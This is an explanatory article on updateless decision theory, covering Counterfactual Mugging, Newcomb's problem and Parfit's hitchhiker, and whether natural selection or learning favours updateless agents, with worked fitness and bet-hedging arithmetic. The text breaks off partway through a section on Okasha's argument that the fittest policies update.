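# Updateless decision theory and whether learning agents are selected for it

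## Updateless choice and the Counterfactual Mugging

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose behaviour others can predict. An agent that follows it works out which plan had the best expected results before any evidence came in, then carries out that plan whatever it has since observed. Under standard theories, the agent first revises its beliefs in light of what it has seen, then picks the act that now looks best. The two methods nearly always lead to the same act. They differ when someone rewards or punishes an agent for what it would have done in circumstances that never arose, and in these cases an updateless agent will sometimes accept a guaranteed loss. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether that is rational, and whether evolution, training by reward or an agent's own reflection on how it decides would tend to produce such agents.

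### The problem and its arithmetic

The usual test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of updateless choice took place. Nesov imagines Omega, a being that never lies and always predicts decisions correctly. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

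Nesov rules out the obvious independent reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it had no chance to sign a contract that would force it to pay. It will never meet Omega again, so paying brings no later benefit. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of reality, which removes the consolation that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might offer, on which other outcomes happen in other branches.

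A *policy* is a plan that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every observation the agent might make. Here the agent only has to decide how to respond to Omega's request, so there are two simple policies to compare.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
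| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, only the third column is relevant to predicting what will happen next. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The agent's goals are the same in both calculations, and only the probabilities differ.

The 0.5 in the table is a *prior* probability, which the agent assigns before taking the evidence into account. Paying can still be the better policy if the coin is biased or the predictor is imperfect. If the prior probability of tails is *q*, the policy of paying is worth 10,000(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below 100/101, or about 0.99. If the coin is fair but Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability *r*, a payer collects the $10,000 after heads with probability *r* and a refuser with probability 1 − *r*. Paying is then better whenever 5,000(2*r*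 − 1) exceeds 50, which requires Omega to be only slightly better than chance, with *r* above 0.505.

The prior must also cover which predictors the agent might meet. A reply under Nesov's post introduces No-mega, an equally honest predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing has one of $10,000*p*, so refusing is better once *p* reaches about a third. Another post on the forum, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, raises the question of where the 0.5 comes from, since the agent learns of the coin only when Omega mentions it. A thought experiment can stipulate the prior, but for an agent shaped by evolution or training, the mix of predictors in its past would have to set it.

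### The rival theories of choice

*Updating* means replacing prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed, and choosing by the new ones. The two best-known decision theories both update. Given what the agent now believes, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, while causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference using two averages. For an act *a* and utility *U*, EDT maximises E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the expected utility given the information that the agent does *a*. CDT maximises E(*U*(*a*)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* without changing anything upstream of it.

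The two averages differ in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with a 99% record forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. The predictor has left, and the agent may take the opaque box or both. Agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000 in either case. Sjölander reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that taking both is clearly correct in some realistic versions of the problem.

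In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. If the agent does see two full boxes, EDT now agrees with CDT that it should take both. The agent can already see the million, so its choice gives no further evidence about whether the money is there, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

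Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a less artificial setting. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. Once there, the agent has nothing to gain by paying, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. The driver foresees this and drives off. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent disposed to pay can expect to lose about $11,000, compared with about $990,000 for an agent disposed to refuse.

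Yudkowsky and Soares take such results as evidence against both theories, because agents that would pay the driver, or leave the visible $1,000, end up richer. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of their paper, replies that the agents who fare best are not always the ones who choose rationally. On that view it is rational to take both transparent boxes, although most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

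Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) brought UDT into this debate in August 2009, about five months after Nesov's post, though according to *Timeline of decision theory* it did not yet use the name. Dai describes an agent as a program that takes all its memories and sense data as one long input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, possibly in several places. The agent works out how the world-programs it cares about would run if it returned each possible output for that input, and picks the output with the best expected result.

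On this approach, Counterfactual Mugging can be written in a few lines of code. In the tails case, the world-program runs the agent and deducts $100 if it pays. In the heads case, it runs Omega's forecast of the same agent and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that the agent pays. The agent's single output affects both cases, and each case keeps its prior weight of one half because the agent never rules out worlds that contradict its input. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that learning one is in the tails world changes nothing, since the theory does not update.

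Dai's first version chose an output for the input at hand. He later moved to choosing a whole policy, for a reason that *Updateless Decision Theory*, the reference entry on LessWrong, illustrates with another coin. An agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, would have chosen differently. An agent that optimises one output at a time may settle on $10 if its prior leads it to expect that its counterpart will do so. An agent that optimises the whole plan chooses $20 on both sides. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the policy version as a formula:

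EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*), summed over all *E*

Here *f* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, *E* is a way the world-programs might run, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The agent first finds the mapping with the highest expected utility, then looks up its input in that mapping. UDT in this sense means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior and following it whatever the agent observes.

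The rule combines two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein (2015) treat separately in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. One is policy selection, which makes the theory updateless. The other concerns what an agent may regard as depending on its choice. Two calculators working on the same sum give matching answers, though neither causes the other's. An agent and an accurate model of it match in the same way, so when the agent considers paying, it should also suppose that the model pays. Logical decision theory (LDT) is the family of theories that treat a choice as fixing the output of the agent's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

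UDT and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) both belong to this family. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. When it observes something, it asks which output for that input would be best, using its original probabilities rather than conditioning them on the observation. In Nesov's case, the heads branch therefore still counts towards the expected value, so FDT recommends paying. Not every theory in the family clearly gives that answer. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, picks an act for each state of knowledge, and it is unclear whether it recommends paying in the Counterfactual Mugging.

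| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Parfit's hitchhiker | Counterfactual Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Keep the money | Refuse |
| EDT | Take one | Take both | Keep the money | Refuse |
| UDT, FDT | Take one | Take one | Pay | Pay |

EDT gives weight to the link between an act and a prediction, but it still refuses to pay in the last column. The link matters only if the coin lands heads, and an agent that has updated on tails gives heads a probability of zero.

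*Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an EDT agent able to commit itself at any time before learning the result of the toss would commit to paying. A CDT agent would do so only if it got the chance before Omega scanned it to make the prediction. After the scan, its commitment can no longer affect Omega's model, so it declines even if the coin has not yet landed. This is why policy selection alone does not turn CDT into UDT. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a blackmailer who works from an old copy of an agent's source code. A CDT agent that selects policies still gives in to him, because it assumes its choice of policy cannot affect the old copy.

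### Where the benefit goes

The table groups Counterfactual Mugging with problems that differ from it in a way that matters for selection. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, distinguishes the two kinds in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In "all-upside" cases, an agent does better in its actual situation by choosing from an earlier point of view. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor forecast. Counterfactual Mugging is the standard "mixed-upside" case, in which the gain goes to a possible self in another branch that the deciding agent no longer believes in.

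Parfit's hitchhiker is an all-upside case. Nearly every agent that reaches the city is there because it is the kind that pays, so the $1,000 goes with a benefit the agent has already received in the same branch. An observer who compared the lives of payers and refusers would see the advantage directly. In the Counterfactual Mugging, an agent that pays Omega is $100 poorer than one that refuses in the same branch, and no later event makes up the difference. The observer would have to look at the heads branch as well to see any advantage in paying.

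A commenter objected that in both kinds of case the gains go to different possible selves. The commenter saw the true difference as whether the agent's choice can rule out the world it seems to be in, which is possible in Agent Simulates Predictor but not when facing Omega, where the agent exists whatever it does. Demski agreed and restated his distinction, saying that all-upside choices rule out worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while mixed-upside choices are gambles whose merit depends on the prior.

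That dependence makes the second kind harder to define as well as harder to accept. If Omega's "coin" is whether some large number is prime, an agent has to decide how much arithmetic to do before it fixes its policy. Demski sees no natural stopping point between too little arithmetic, which leaves the agent knowing nothing useful about the problem, and too much, after which it knows the answer and refuses to pay.

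He also notes that one can build decision theories that handle the all-upside cases but fail the mixed ones, while the reverse seems unlikely. So even if we found that some learning process produces agents that take one box, or pay the driver, we still wouldn't know whether it produces agents that pay Omega.

### When the best policy and the best act coincide

In most decisions none of this makes any difference. Suppose that an agent will make some observation *x* and then act, that its plans do not affect which observation it makes, and that its payoff depends only on the state of the world and the act it takes. The expected value of a policy π is then

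EU(π) = Σ *P*(*x*) · E(*U* | *x*, π(*x*)), summed over all *x*

Each term contains only the act that the policy assigns to that observation, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. The act that maximises the term for *x* is the best act given *x*. Choosing a policy in advance therefore gives the same result as updating on the observation and then choosing an act.

In an example from Dai's post, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and an agent must state, before each draw, the probability that the next ball is red. It earns a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability it gave to the actual outcome. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is also the probability an agent would reach by updating after every draw. Soares and Fallenstein conclude more generally that an agent that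 selects policies can always behave like one that updates, by selecting the policy of updating, but that the reverse is not always possible.

Counterfactual Mugging breaks one of the assumptions behind the sum, because the term for heads contains the act that the policy assigns to tails. The transparent Newcomb problem breaks another, because the chance of seeing two full boxes depends on what the agent would do on seeing them. Both problems involve a *policy-dependent payoff*, a reward that depends on what the agent would do or is likely to do, and not only on what it does. Without such payoffs, an updateless agent and an updating one with the same prior and goals do equally well at everything, so selection based on results could not favor either. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) accordingly treats the disagreements between EDT, CDT and FDT as confined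 to niche cases.

How small the niche is depends on how often others read an agent's character. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that is equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging but works without Omega. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may reveal it. Bob, who knows how she plays, then estimates the probability that her card is high, and she loses more money the higher his estimate. If her card is low, she loses least by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high. Suppose that her loss in dollars is the square of Bob's probability. Always showing low cards costs her nothing when the card is low and a dollar when it is high, an average of 50 cents. Never showing a card costs her 25 cents every time, because Bob's estimate stays at one half. To get the lower average, she must keep her low cards hidden, losing 25 cents she could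 have saved, in order to lose less when her card is high.

Threats work similarly. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. If Bob steals anyway, carrying out the threat only makes her worse off, so under standard game theory she should let it go. A policy of following through may still benefit her overall if it deters most thefts, but that benefit comes only in the cases where Bob decides not to steal.

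### Acting updatelessly and reasoning updatelessly

An agent can hand over the $100 without going through any of the reasoning above. Under the formula in McAllister's account, an agent that has found the best mapping and remembers it need not calculate expected utilities again. A device given the finished mapping by someone else would behave identically without ever having compared two policies. A comment under Dai's post imagines such a case, in which a creator writes down the best output for every possible input in one enormous table.

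*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a less mechanical way to reach the same behaviour, in which people keep their ordinary decision theory and add a separate consideration, something like cooperation with their past selves.

An agent may also pay because it is unsure whether it is being simulated. To make its prediction after heads, Omega may have to simulate the agent being asked for money, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the original's wealth, then paying has a half chance of causing a $10,000 gain and a half chance of causing a $100 loss, so a CDT agent will pay even after updating on everything it knows. However, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that there is a simple decision problem in which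 CDT cannot reproduce the uniquely best advance policy when combined with any theory of such "self-locating" beliefs from a broad class that the paper defines.

Refusal is just as ambiguous. An agent that follows UDT exactly will refuse Omega if its prior probability of tails was 0.995, or if it expected to meet No-mega more often than about one time in three. Its answer in a single case therefore does not show whether it updates. An observer would need to know its prior or see how its choices change with the odds and payoffs.

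Whether a process produces agents that *act* as UDT recommends is a separate question from whether those agents *reason* as UDT does, which requires far more. *Embedded Agency* points out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise, which no animal or trained network can do. It also suggests that UDT might still describe what people do implicitly when they keep secrets and get good results. Evolution and training by reward select first for behavior. Two agents that make the same choices in every situation they faced during selection will earn the same rewards, even if one compares policies under a prior and the other just has a habit of paying.

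## The case that selection favours updateless behaviour

A heritable disposition, such as a quick temper or a habit of returning favours, affects what its carriers do in many situations over a lifetime. Whether it spreads depends on how many offspring they leave in total. A disposition can therefore harm its carriers every time they act on it and still spread, as long as having it benefits them more at other times. Advocates of the evolutionary argument for UDT claim on this basis that evolution selects the best policy over a lifetime rather than the best act in each situation, so evolved creatures should behave roughly as updateless agents would.

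The claim concerns behaviour and not reasoning: selection is supposed to leave animals with drives and feelings that produce much the same acts as UDT would. In symbols, the average number of offspring that carriers of a genotype *g* leave is

*W*(*g*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *g*) · *w*(*s*, *g*), summed over all situations *s*

Here *P*(*s* | *g*) is how often carriers of *g* are in situation *s*, and *w*(*s*, *g*) is how much that situation adds to their number of offspring. Both can depend on the whole disposition, because other creatures may treat a vengeful animal differently from a meek one. An agent that updates considers only its current situation and treats being there as settled. Selection acts on the whole sum, which has the same form as the expected value of a policy, with the frequencies that ancestors encountered in place of the prior.

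Advocates also say that a creature acts as it would have wanted to commit itself at birth, or more exactly at the last mutation, when the present version of its genes first appeared. Suppose a predictor made its forecast by studying the creature's ancestors before that mutation. The new disposition could not have influenced the forecast, so carriers would gain nothing by paying the predictor, and selection would favour those who refused. An evolved creature thus resembles the CDT agent that will commit itself before Omega's scan but not after it.

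### Revenge and anger

The main example is revenge, which works like Alice's threat to hunt Bob down if he stole from her. Thieves who can tell vengeful people from forgiving ones will prefer to rob the forgiving. Suppose a victim loses 10 units in a robbery and another 20 by taking revenge. If thieves rob forgiving people in 30% of seasons, the forgiving lose 3 units a season on average. If thieves rob vengeful people in only 5% of seasons, the vengeful lose 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units. The vengeful do better overall, although each act of revenge loses them 20 units and gains them nothing. If a victim loses *L* in a robbery and another *c* by taking revenge, a vengeful person does better than a forgiving one when being vengeful cuts the rate of robbery to less than *L*/(*L* + *c*) of what it would otherwise be, which is a third in this case.

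Advocates compare this to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, when the agent sees that the second box is empty. The predictor expected it to take both boxes and left out the million. The agent can take the $1,000 or leave that behind too. If the predictor also considers what agents do when they see an empty box, those who would refuse the $1,000 out of spite find the box empty less often. People behave this way because they are angry at whoever withheld the larger reward, not because they reason about what would have happened. Their anger makes them willing to lose a little more to prove the prediction wrong.

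Revenge also has an ordinary causal benefit, since other people hear about it and leave the avenger alone. Advocates of the evolutionary argument grant this, but think that most people want revenge more than a CDT agent's concern for its reputation would justify. They offer this as an impression, not a measurement. Even if they are right, reputation might explain the extra desire for revenge. Ancestors who lived in small groups, where nearly every act of revenge had witnesses, could have evolved strong anger solely because of its effect on their reputations. Their descendants would feel the same anger towards strangers they will never meet again. So excessive revenge is consistent with the updateless account but doesn't favour it over the causal one.

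Both explanations also place the losses and benefits of revenge within one life. The person who loses something by taking revenge this season is the one thieves avoid in other seasons, and both effects influence how many offspring that person has. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent that pays never gets anything back, so the example of revenge does not by itself show that selection could favour paying there.

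### Parental care and the hitchhiker

Silas Barta's LessWrong post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* applies the argument to morality as a whole. Barta begins with a simplified version of Parfit's hitchhiker. Omega finds an agent dying in the desert and rescues it only if it predicts that the agent will pay one cent afterwards. The two never speak, so the agent makes no promise. Every agent that wakes up in safety pays, even though it can see that paying will do it no further good. Barta uses the term "Parfitian filter" for a situation that only such agents can get through.

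Barta then treats reproduction as a filter of this kind. Parents make great sacrifices to care for their children, and genes that built parents without the urge to do so have mostly disappeared. Natural selection corresponds to Omega, and a mind passed down the generations corresponds to the hitchhiker. Barta offers two theories of parental care. Parents may value their children's welfare as well as their own, or they may value only their own but be limited to decision theories that could survive natural selection. Both theories predict the same behaviour, and he prefers the second because it assumes fewer basic values.

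On this view, moral feelings are what following such a decision theory feels like from the inside. Barta borrows a distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* between choices that bring about a goal and choices that go together with its achievement without causing it. Someone who makes the second kind of choice cannot point to any future benefit, and so may say only that the act is right. Barta cites experiments, reviewed by the philosopher Joshua Greene, in which researchers gave people moral dilemmas without the bad consequences that people usually appeal to. The subjects kept to their judgements anyway. Greene interpreted this as rationalisation, but Barta thinks some of them may have been responding to a real benefit that is not causal.

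Critics object that natural selection is not a predictor. Omega examines the hitchhiker, uses what it finds to decide whether to help, and later collects its cent. Selection involves no examination or offer, and the parent's sacrifice goes to a child who never did anything for the parent. A parent may also look after its children even though its own parents neglected it, whereas a hitchhiker owes no money to a driver who never gave it a lift. Defenders of the analogy answer that any process that lets through agents with one disposition and stops the rest would have the same effect, even with no mind behind it.

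That answer is fair up to a point, but the two cases still differ in the order of events. The hitchhiker's rescue comes before the payment and depends on a forecast of it, whereas a parent's care comes before the child's survival and causes it. A gene for parental care spreads because care works, without anyone having to predict the parent's behaviour. There is no policy-dependent payoff, and without one an updating agent and an updateless agent with the same goals do equally well. The parent seems to act against its own interests only if it values nothing but its own welfare, which is the point in dispute.

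The first reply under Barta's post offers a rival account, in which people have a more or less standard decision theory and selection adjusted what they want and how well they can hide it. On this account, selection made people poor liars, good at spotting lies in others, and averse to breaking promises. The hitchhiker can then sincerely promise to pay, and the driver, who is not omniscient, sees no sign of a lie and offers the lift. In the city, the hitchhiker pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money, and even a CDT agent with those desires would do the same.

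Watching hitchhikers could never settle which account is correct, but the two make different predictions about Counterfactual Mugging. In that case the agent has promised Omega nothing, so a dislike of breaking promises gives it no reason to pay. If selection works by adding one desire at a time, it would produce creatures that look updateless in situations their ancestors often faced and update everywhere else.

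### Shared genes and shared programs

Another difficulty is what counts as a copy. An FDT agent counts anything that runs the same decision procedure, whatever it is made of. Two organisms might work in exactly the same way but have entirely different genomes. FDT would have each choose as though it were choosing for both, but selection would probably not lead them to do so.

The reason is that relatives can share a mutation, while members of unrelated species do not. Suppose members of two unrelated species meet in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can help the other at some disadvantage to itself. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but each does best by accepting help and giving none. As long as the two species run the same procedure, everyone helps. Then a mutation makes some members of one species stop helping. The other species is unaffected, so the mutants still receive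 help without giving any, and they spread. Siblings, by contrast, can inherit the same mutation from a parent, so a sibling that refuses to help is more likely to have siblings that refuse to help it.

At least one advocate of the evolutionary argument accepted that, for this reason, selection favours something other than FDT, and added that both genes and programs can be shared to varying degrees. The same advocate then began to doubt the broader claim. Relatives may cooperate because they have a common goal of spreading the genes they share, rather than because their decisions are correlated.

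Hamilton's rule, biology's standard account of how helping evolves among relatives, supports that doubt. A gene for helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a helper that loses one offspring must gain its sibling more than two. A CDT agent that valued its sibling's offspring half as much as its own would make the same choice, even if it saw no connection between its decision and its sibling's.

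### Competition between decision theories

Another argument concerns which agents would survive competition if they already followed different decision theories. CDT agents refuse to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even with exact copies of themselves, so groups of agents that do cooperate should outgrow them. EDT agents can cooperate with their copies, but they die in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker because the driver predicts that they won't pay once they reach town. That leaves agents in the LDT family. Supporters add that this selection is already happening among nations and companies. They say the dominant ones tend to be partly transparent or bound by public rules, and that trustworthiness is profitable because others look for partners who keep their word.

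*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares FDT with CDT and EDT and considers what the differences imply for how FDT agents and people behave. A comparison that starts with FDT agents already in the population can show only what happens once they exist, not how the correlation between their choices would evolve.

Agents that are ready to cooperate with their own kind must also be able to recognise it, and a small model shows how accurately. Let help cost the giver 1 and bring the receiver 3. Conditional helpers make up a share *p* of the population and help whenever the signal says that the partner is another helper. The others never help. If signals are correct with probability *r*, a helper's average advantage over a non-helper is

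3*p*(2*r* − 1) − [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

The first term is the extra help that helpers receive. The bracket is what they lose by giving help, including help wasted on partners they have misread. When helpers are half the population, they do better than non-helpers only if *r* is above two thirds. When signals are 90% accurate, helpers do better only if they already make up more than a sixteenth of the population. A few helpers among many non-helpers will do worse unless they meet each other more often than they would by chance.

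Mimics would do even better by giving off a helper's signals and never helping. Any signal reliable enough to support cooperation is also worth faking, and the evolution of signalling has largely been an arms race between signals and their imitations. A creature can likewise pass Barta's filter by fooling Omega and keep its cent.

Even where cooperators win, we cannot tell from this argument how much correlation the winning theory assumes between an agent's choice and its partner's. Suppose agents are often cloned with small errors and then play against their imperfect copies. An agent of the LDT family could assume that a copy's choice is certain to match its own, matches it nine times in ten, or is barely connected to it. Selection would favour whichever assumption fitted the partners that agents usually met. If most partners were strangers, the winning theory might be hard to tell from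 CDT.

The result also depends on what the environment rewards. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the claim that one-boxers do better in expectation than two-boxers because the two differ only in Newcomb's problem. He replies that they could also differ elsewhere, and uses a further case, "Newcomb's Revenge", to show that a disposition to one-box helps only where something rewards it. No-mega, the predictor that pays people who would refuse Omega, shows the same for Counterfactual Mugging. An argument from selection therefore needs evidence about which predictors were common, and the competition argument has good evidence only for ordinary ones, such as trading partners who prefer honest people. Such partners reward a trustworthy agent in the actual world, so selection by them would produce agents that pay the driver, but not necessarily agents that pay Omega.

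### Separate coins and shared coins

In a population, other carriers of a gene for paying in Counterfactual Mugging can take the place of the possible self that gains. When one carrier's coin lands tails, another's may have landed heads, and the other carrier's winnings are real offspring with the gene. Whether this is enough to make paying spread depends on how the coins are distributed.

Suppose that every individual meets Omega once in its life, that Omega can tell payers from refusers without error, and that offspring inherit their parent's type. A payer leaves 1.5 offspring on average if the coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails, while a refuser leaves 1 in either case.

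| How the coin is shared | Payers' growth per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A separate coin for each individual | 1.05 | Payers spread |
| One coin for all, tossed anew in each generation | About 0.95 | Payers die out |
| One coin for all, tossed once, lands tails | 0.6 | Payers lose at once |

With separate coins, about half the payers in a large population get heads in any generation. A thousand payers leave 750 + 300 = 1,050 offspring, so they grow by the *arithmetic mean* of the two results, 1.05. If the environment can support them, there are about 130 times as many payers after a hundred generations, while the number of refusers has not changed, so the gene for paying takes over the population. Each payer whose coin lands tails still leaves fewer offspring than a refuser would, so an observer who compared only the individuals that Omega had asked for payment would conclude that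 paying was a mistake.

If everyone shares a coin, the whole population of payers grows by half or shrinks by 40% together. One generation of heads and one of tails leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original number, so the growth rate per generation is now the *geometric mean*, the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. After a hundred generations with equal numbers of heads and tails, about half a percent of the payers remain. The population grows only if at least 56 of the hundred tosses are heads, which has a probability of about 14%. Over a thousand generations, the probability of growth falls to about one in 7,000.

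The *expected* number of payers still rises by 5% a generation, because a few lucky histories contain enormous numbers of them. An updateless agent that wanted as many descendants as possible on average would therefore pay, and its descendants would almost certainly dwindle. Selection instead favours agents that act as if to maximise the expected logarithm of their descendants' numbers, so when the coin is shared it resembles a cautious kind of updateless choice. Paying can still win if the reward is large enough. If heads doubled the payers' numbers, the geometric mean would be the square root of 1.2, about 1.10, and payers would spread even though refusers would do better whenever the coin landed tails.

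At the original stakes, a mixed policy beats both of the simple ones. A genotype that makes a random quarter of its carriers payers and the rest refusers multiplies by 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.125 after heads and by 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9 after tails. The product is 1.0125, or growth by a factor of about 1.006 per generation. No other proportion of payers does better. Over a hundred generations with equal heads and tails, this genotype almost doubles in number, while the refusers stay level and the pure payers nearly vanish. Selection can therefore favour paying by some carriers even under a shared coin that would wipe out a genotype that always paid.

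### What bet-hedging shows about the coins

Biologists have worked on the same mathematics for decades to study how organisms cope with unpredictable environments. Lewontin and Cohen derived the basic result in 1969. As *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) states it, the growth rate equals the arithmetic mean when a risk strikes individuals independently, and the geometric mean when the same risk strikes everyone together. Each individual's own chances are the same in both cases, so an agent that calculated only those chances would see no difference between the two.

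*Bet-hedging* is a strategy that lowers a genotype's arithmetic mean fitness but raises its geometric mean fitness. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, similarly define a bet-hedger as a strategy that selection favours over a rival with higher average fitness, because the bet-hedger's fitness varies less. They illustrate the idea with a habitat that alternates between a short wet season and a long dry one. A species could raise its average fitness by specialising in the dry season, but it would then lose heavily in every wet one. In many desert annuals, only some of the seeds germinate in a given year. Seeds that stay dormant in a good year miss a chance to grow, but the genotype survives droughts because some of its seeds stayed dormant.

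*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes two kinds of bet-hedging. Conservative bet-hedgers all take a safer course, as the refusers do in the example above. Diversifying bet-hedgers vary among themselves, which weakens the correlation in fitness between individuals with the same genotype. The genotype that makes a quarter of its carriers pay is diversifying, because the random split among carriers makes part of their shared risk independent for each individual.

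The effect of correlation also appears in simulations. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, asked whether selection for bet-hedging would work against strategies that take risks for a higher average return. The risk-taking strategies evolved in fine-grained environments, where conditions vary between individuals, making individuals' fortunes less correlated. Payers spread under the same conditions in the example. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) cites a similar argument made by the economist Arthur Robson in 1996, that natural selection should make agents more averse to shared risks than to individual ones.

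This evidence supports the claim that selection works on policies, since bet-hedging would not evolve if selection favoured the best act in each year separately. But none of it involves predictors. A seed's prospects depend on the rain and on whether it germinates, and the rain does not depend on what the seed would have done in other weather. The evidence therefore confirms that selection averages over good and bad luck, but it does not show whether ancestors met enough creatures that could detect their dispositions.

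Some of the evidence for bet-hedging is also weaker than it looks. *Adaptive noise* says researchers often describe variation among microbes as bet-hedging, apparently just because the variation exists. It also holds that the genotype with the highest geometric mean fitness will win. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* disputes that geometric mean fitness is enough to predict the winner. It cites Weissman and colleagues, who found that when two strategies differ in geometric mean by about 0.01, the one more likely to take over can change at a population size of around a hundred. The mixed genotype's advantage over refusers is smaller, about 0.006, so it might well lose in a small population. The pure payers' disadvantage is much larger, about 0.05 per generation.

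*Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* describes a case between separate coins and a single shared one, which it calls heritable risk. A newborn's fitness is correlated with its parent's, through genes or imitation, but the fitness of two random members of the population is barely correlated. In the extreme case, Omega tosses one coin for each family and applies the result to all later generations. Half the paying families then multiply by 1.5 each generation and half by 0.6. After ten generations, the lucky families have grown about 58-fold and payers as a whole about 29-fold, compared with about 1.6-fold if each individual had its own coin. Paying spreads faster even though each family's coin is tossed only once. Almost all the payers alive by then belong to lucky families, which Omega has never asked to pay.

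So selection can favour paying even if a lineage doesn't face repeated tosses. It is enough that other carriers of the disposition got heads, in the same generation or an earlier one, and left descendants who still carry it. Selection can therefore make creatures updateless about such coins. It favours the disposition with the best average result when each creature's toss is separate, and a more cautious one when a whole generation shares the same toss.

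If a single coin toss applies to everyone and lands tails, no payers receive the reward for heads. If Omega makes its demand in one generation, payers who began as half the population fall to 37.5% of it. If Omega returns in every generation because of the same toss, they fall to 0.6% after ten. Heads had a prior probability of one half, but it never happened and so contributed no offspring. Selection therefore favours creatures that refuse to pay, as updating recommends. The same holds when the "coin" is a fact of arithmetic, such as whether a particular number is prime, because the answer is the same for every creature.

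## The case that learning produces agents that update

Advocates of evolved updatelessness start from the premise that selection compares whole policies. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, Okasha (2012) concludes from the same premise that the fittest organisms behave as if they updated. Another argument that learning favors updating is that many machine learning methods credit each reward to a single act and never compare policies.

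### Why the fittest policy usually updates

In Okasha's example, an organism forages where there may be a snake, a leopard or no predator. The table gives the number of offspring it gains from each act, with the probability of each state in brackets.

| | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

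Before acting, the organism receives a signal that reliably shows whether a predator is near, but not which kind. With two signals and three acts, there are nine policies. An organism that ignores the signal and always stays put gains 5 on average. A cautious organism flees when the signal is "unsafe". This guarantees it at least 1, and it averages 5.67. An organism that updates reasons, or acts as if it reasoned, that after an unsafe signal, a snake is twice as likely as a leopard. Climbing is then worth 8/3 and fleeing 4/3, so it climbs and averages 6.33.

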